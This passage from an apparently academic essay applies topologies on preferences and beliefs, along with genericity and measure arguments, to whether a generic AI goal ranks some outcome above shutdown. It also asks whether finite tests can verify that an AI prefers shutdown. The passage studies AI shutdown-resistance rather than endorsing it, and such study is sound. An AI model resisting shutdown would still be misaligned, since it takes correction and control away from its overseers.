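If we exclude only total indifference, Schenone finds that any preference can change continuously into any other, but some distinct preferences have no disjoint neighbourhoods. If we exclude all ties, distinct preferences do have disjoint neighbourhoods, but no preference can change continuously into another. Schenone infers that a strict preference cannot change slightly. This is right when there are finitely many outcomes, but when there are infinitely many, every neighbourhood of a strict preference contains others that differ from it only in how they rank outcomes far down the list.

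The final topology on preferences depends on the topology we start with on utility functions, so it doesn't settle the question about shutdown. If we start with the pointwise topology, as Schenone does, the preferences over lotteries that rank shutdown first are nowhere dense. They form a closed set, since preferring outcome *j* to shutdown is an open condition for each *j*, and this set has empty interior because the set of utility functions that represent them does. If we start with the uniform topology, the preferences that rank shutdown first contain a non-empty open set. This set comes from the goals under which shutdown beats every other outcome by more than half the difference between the goal's supremum and infimum. These goals form a non-empty open set, and rescaling a goal keeps it in the set.

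#### Beliefs in games

Game theorists have met the same problem with beliefs. What a player does can depend on what she believes about the world, what she believes the other player believes, and so on. Game theorists call this infinite hierarchy of beliefs the player's *type*. In the *product topology*, types converge if their beliefs converge at each level separately, just as goals converge pointwise if their values converge at each outcome.

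Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris's *Topologies on types* (2006) uses a version of Rubinstein's electronic mail game to show what this leaves out. Two players each choose whether to invest. A player who invests gains 1 if conditions are good and the other player invests too, and otherwise loses 2. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. If it is common knowledge that conditions are good, investing is reasonable for a player who expects the other to invest.

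Now suppose that the players know conditions are good, know that they know it, and so on, but only up to some level. A player who knows that conditions are bad won't invest. The game is set up so that a player at the next level thinks the other player is more likely than not to be at the level below, and so not to invest. Her expected loss from investing would be more than 1/2, so she won't invest either. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. Even a player with a million levels of knowledge won't invest, although as the number of levels grows, these types converge in the product topology to the type with common knowledge.

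Dekel and colleagues propose a *strategic topology* instead. For each game and action, they find the smallest ε at which the action is rationalizable to within ε. An action meets this standard if it survives when we repeatedly delete actions that, under every belief about what the other player might still do, fall more than ε short of the best response. Types converge if these numbers converge for every game and action. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes this as the coarsest topology that makes rationalizable behaviour continuous. If analysts counted any more changes to beliefs as small, some of their predictions would not be robust.

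The strategic topology is strictly finer than the product topology, and it changes what is generic. Dekel and colleagues cite Yildiz's result that types with a unique rationalizable action form an open dense set in the product topology, but in the strategic topology some open sets consist entirely of types with several rationalizable actions. Types from finite models with a common prior (a single probability distribution from which all players' beliefs derive) are dense in the product topology but not in the strategic one.

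A later dispute about full surplus extraction shows how much can depend on what "generic" means. Full surplus extraction is possible when a seller can design a sale that leaves buyers no gain from their private information. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the generic (im)possibility of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, found it generically impossible when the family of possible priors is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, found it topologically generic. The two papers use different notions of "generic", since Heifetz and Neeman define it geometrically and in terms of measure.

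Topology also matters to the dispute. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Models with Large Type Spaces*, note that Chen and Xiong's method relies on finite approximations and fails if these are not dense in the topology on beliefs. They call genericity results "highly sensitive to the topologies that are used". They prove that full extraction is possible for a residual set of belief functions under any topology that meets some general conditions, as all those in the recent literature do. They still agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world, because a seller would rarely know the buyers' beliefs precisely enough to exploit them.

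Behaviour narrows the choice of topology for goals, but not to one. The strategic topology treats each game separately. Dekel and colleagues also discuss a stronger *uniform strategic topology*, which requires behaviour to be close across all games at once. We face the same choice for goals. If we require an agent's regret to shrink to zero on each finite menu separately, pointwise convergence is enough, and a generic goal ranks something above shutdown. If regret has to shrink at the same rate on all menus, we need uniform convergence, and that claim fails. Choosing between these topologies by behaviour therefore depends on whether we know which menus the AI will face.

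### Doubts about inferring likelihood

Curiel's main objection is to the step from "generic" to "likely". Cosmologists often show that some property of spacetimes is stable or generic in a topology and conclude that the universe probably has it. Curiel argues that this conclusion needs a measure that fits the topology, giving non-empty open sets positive size and meager sets essentially zero size. To show that no natural measure of this kind exists, Curiel cites a theorem about complete, separable linear spaces of infinite dimension. On such a space, any measure that doesn't change when sets are shifted, and that gives every point a neighbourhood of finite size, gives every set size zero.

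We can prove this for real-valued goals whose utilities shrink to zero, with the uniform distance. Some ball of radius r has finite size. For each outcome *i*, raising the utility of *i* at the ball's centre by r/2 gives the centre of a smaller ball of radius r/4. These smaller balls lie inside the first one and don't overlap, since their centres are r/2 apart. They are shifted copies of each other, so they all have the same size, which must be zero because infinitely many of them fit inside a ball of finite size. Countably many balls of radius r/4 cover the whole space, because the goals with finitely many non-zero utilities, all rational, form a countable dense set. So the whole space has size zero.

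Curiel concludes that the space of metrics has no non-trivial Borel measure, where a Borel measure assigns a size to every open set. This overstates the theorem, which excludes only measures that are unchanged by shifting. For goals with values between 0 and 1, drawing each value independently and uniformly defines a probability distribution that gives every non-empty pointwise open set positive probability.

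A better argument for Curiel's scepticism about likelihood applies to any probability distribution over goals that gives no single goal positive probability. Some countable set of goals is dense in the pointwise topology, and around each goal in it we can choose a neighbourhood as improbable as we like. The construction that gave a residual set of real numbers with length zero then gives a residual set of goals with probability zero. So no distribution of this kind makes every pointwise-generic property likely.

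A generic property can still be likely. Ranking something above shutdown is pointwise-generic, and it has probability 1 under independent uniform draws. But that probability was calculated from the draws, and a different distribution could give a different answer. Curiel likewise claims only that the cosmologists' arguments don't support their conclusions, which might still be true. For a sceptic of this kind, "a generic goal resists shutdown" could be a correct theorem without being a reason to expect any AI to resist shutdown.

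One can reply that generic claims are about stability, which doesn't involve a measure, rather than likelihood. Fletcher quotes Geroch as saying that only stable conclusions are of physical interest. If a goal ranks something strictly above shutdown, so does every goal close enough to it, under both the pointwise and the uniform topology. Ranking shutdown first is never stable under the pointwise topology, but it is stable under the uniform topology if shutdown ranks first by a positive margin.

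### What finite tests can establish

Open sets can also be understood in terms of measurement, which is why the pointwise topology might interest someone who has to evaluate an AI. Suppose we can measure the utility of any outcome to within any positive error we choose. Then a set of goals is pointwise open exactly when, for every goal in the set, finitely many such measurements could establish that the goal belongs to it.

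To see why, suppose first that S is pointwise open and contains u. Then S contains every goal within some ε of u on some finite list of outcomes. We measure each listed outcome with an error of at most ε/3. Any goal consistent with the readings is within 2ε/3 of u on the list, so it belongs to S. Conversely, suppose that finitely many measurements would establish that u is in S, whatever the errors within the stated limits. Let δ be the smallest of those limits. If the readings are exactly right, every goal within δ of u on the measured outcomes is also consistent with them. All those goals must therefore be in S, so S contains a neighbourhood of u.

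The set of goals that rank shutdown first contains no non-empty pointwise open set, so no finite series of measurements can establish that a goal belongs to it. However many outcomes we have measured, the AI's goal may still assign a utility of 1 to an outcome we haven't. Two measurements can be enough to show that a goal does not rank shutdown first. If shutdown is worth 0.5 and outcome 7 is worth 0.6, measuring both with errors below 0.025 shows that outcome 7 is better.

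Residual sets can also be described in terms of measurements. In the Banach–Mazur game, two players take turns writing down possible measurement results, each consistent with all the earlier ones, and continue forever. By a theorem about this game, the second player can guarantee that every goal consistent with all the results is in a set S if and only if S is residual. She needs only one turn to guarantee a goal that ranks something above shutdown. She narrows shutdown's value to something below 1 if necessary, then picks an outcome neither player has mentioned and records a value for it above shutdown's. Such an outcome always exists because no finite record covers them all, and the probability of the results doesn't matter.

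Other topologies correspond to better instruments. Fletcher interprets his topology for spacetimes in terms of quantities measurable everywhere with bounded precision, and the open topologies in terms of instruments with arbitrary precision. For goals, the uniform topology corresponds to a survey that measures every outcome with the same maximum error. A survey with a maximum error of 0.01 that gave 0.9 for shutdown and at most 0.1 for every other outcome would establish that shutdown comes first. Nobody can carry out infinitely many measurements, but a proof about the AI's program could take their place if it showed that no outcome except shutdown gets more than 0.1. Weights that grow without limit would require a survey that grows more precise at higher-numbered outcomes.

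Background knowledge can also make up for missing measurements. If we know that the goal comes from a network with a given architecture and a cap on its parameters, the pointwise and uniform topologies agree on the remaining candidates. Finitely many measurements could then establish that shutdown comes first by a margin. Chambers and colleagues find that assumptions matter similarly when an analyst recovers a utility function from choices. Utility functions that fit more and more choices can still converge to the wrong function, even if the complete set of choices would determine the right one. Their positive results assume that people prefer more money to less. We can't make that assumption about goals in general, because an arbitrary list of outcomes has no ordering that every goal must respect.

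On this reading, "a generic goal resists shutdown" is a claim about evidence. Without further assumptions, a finite number of tests can show that an AI prefers some outcome to shutdown, but can't show that it prefers none. Tests can show this if the AI can bring about only a known, finite list of outcomes and prefers shutdown to each of the others by a margin that our measurements can detect.
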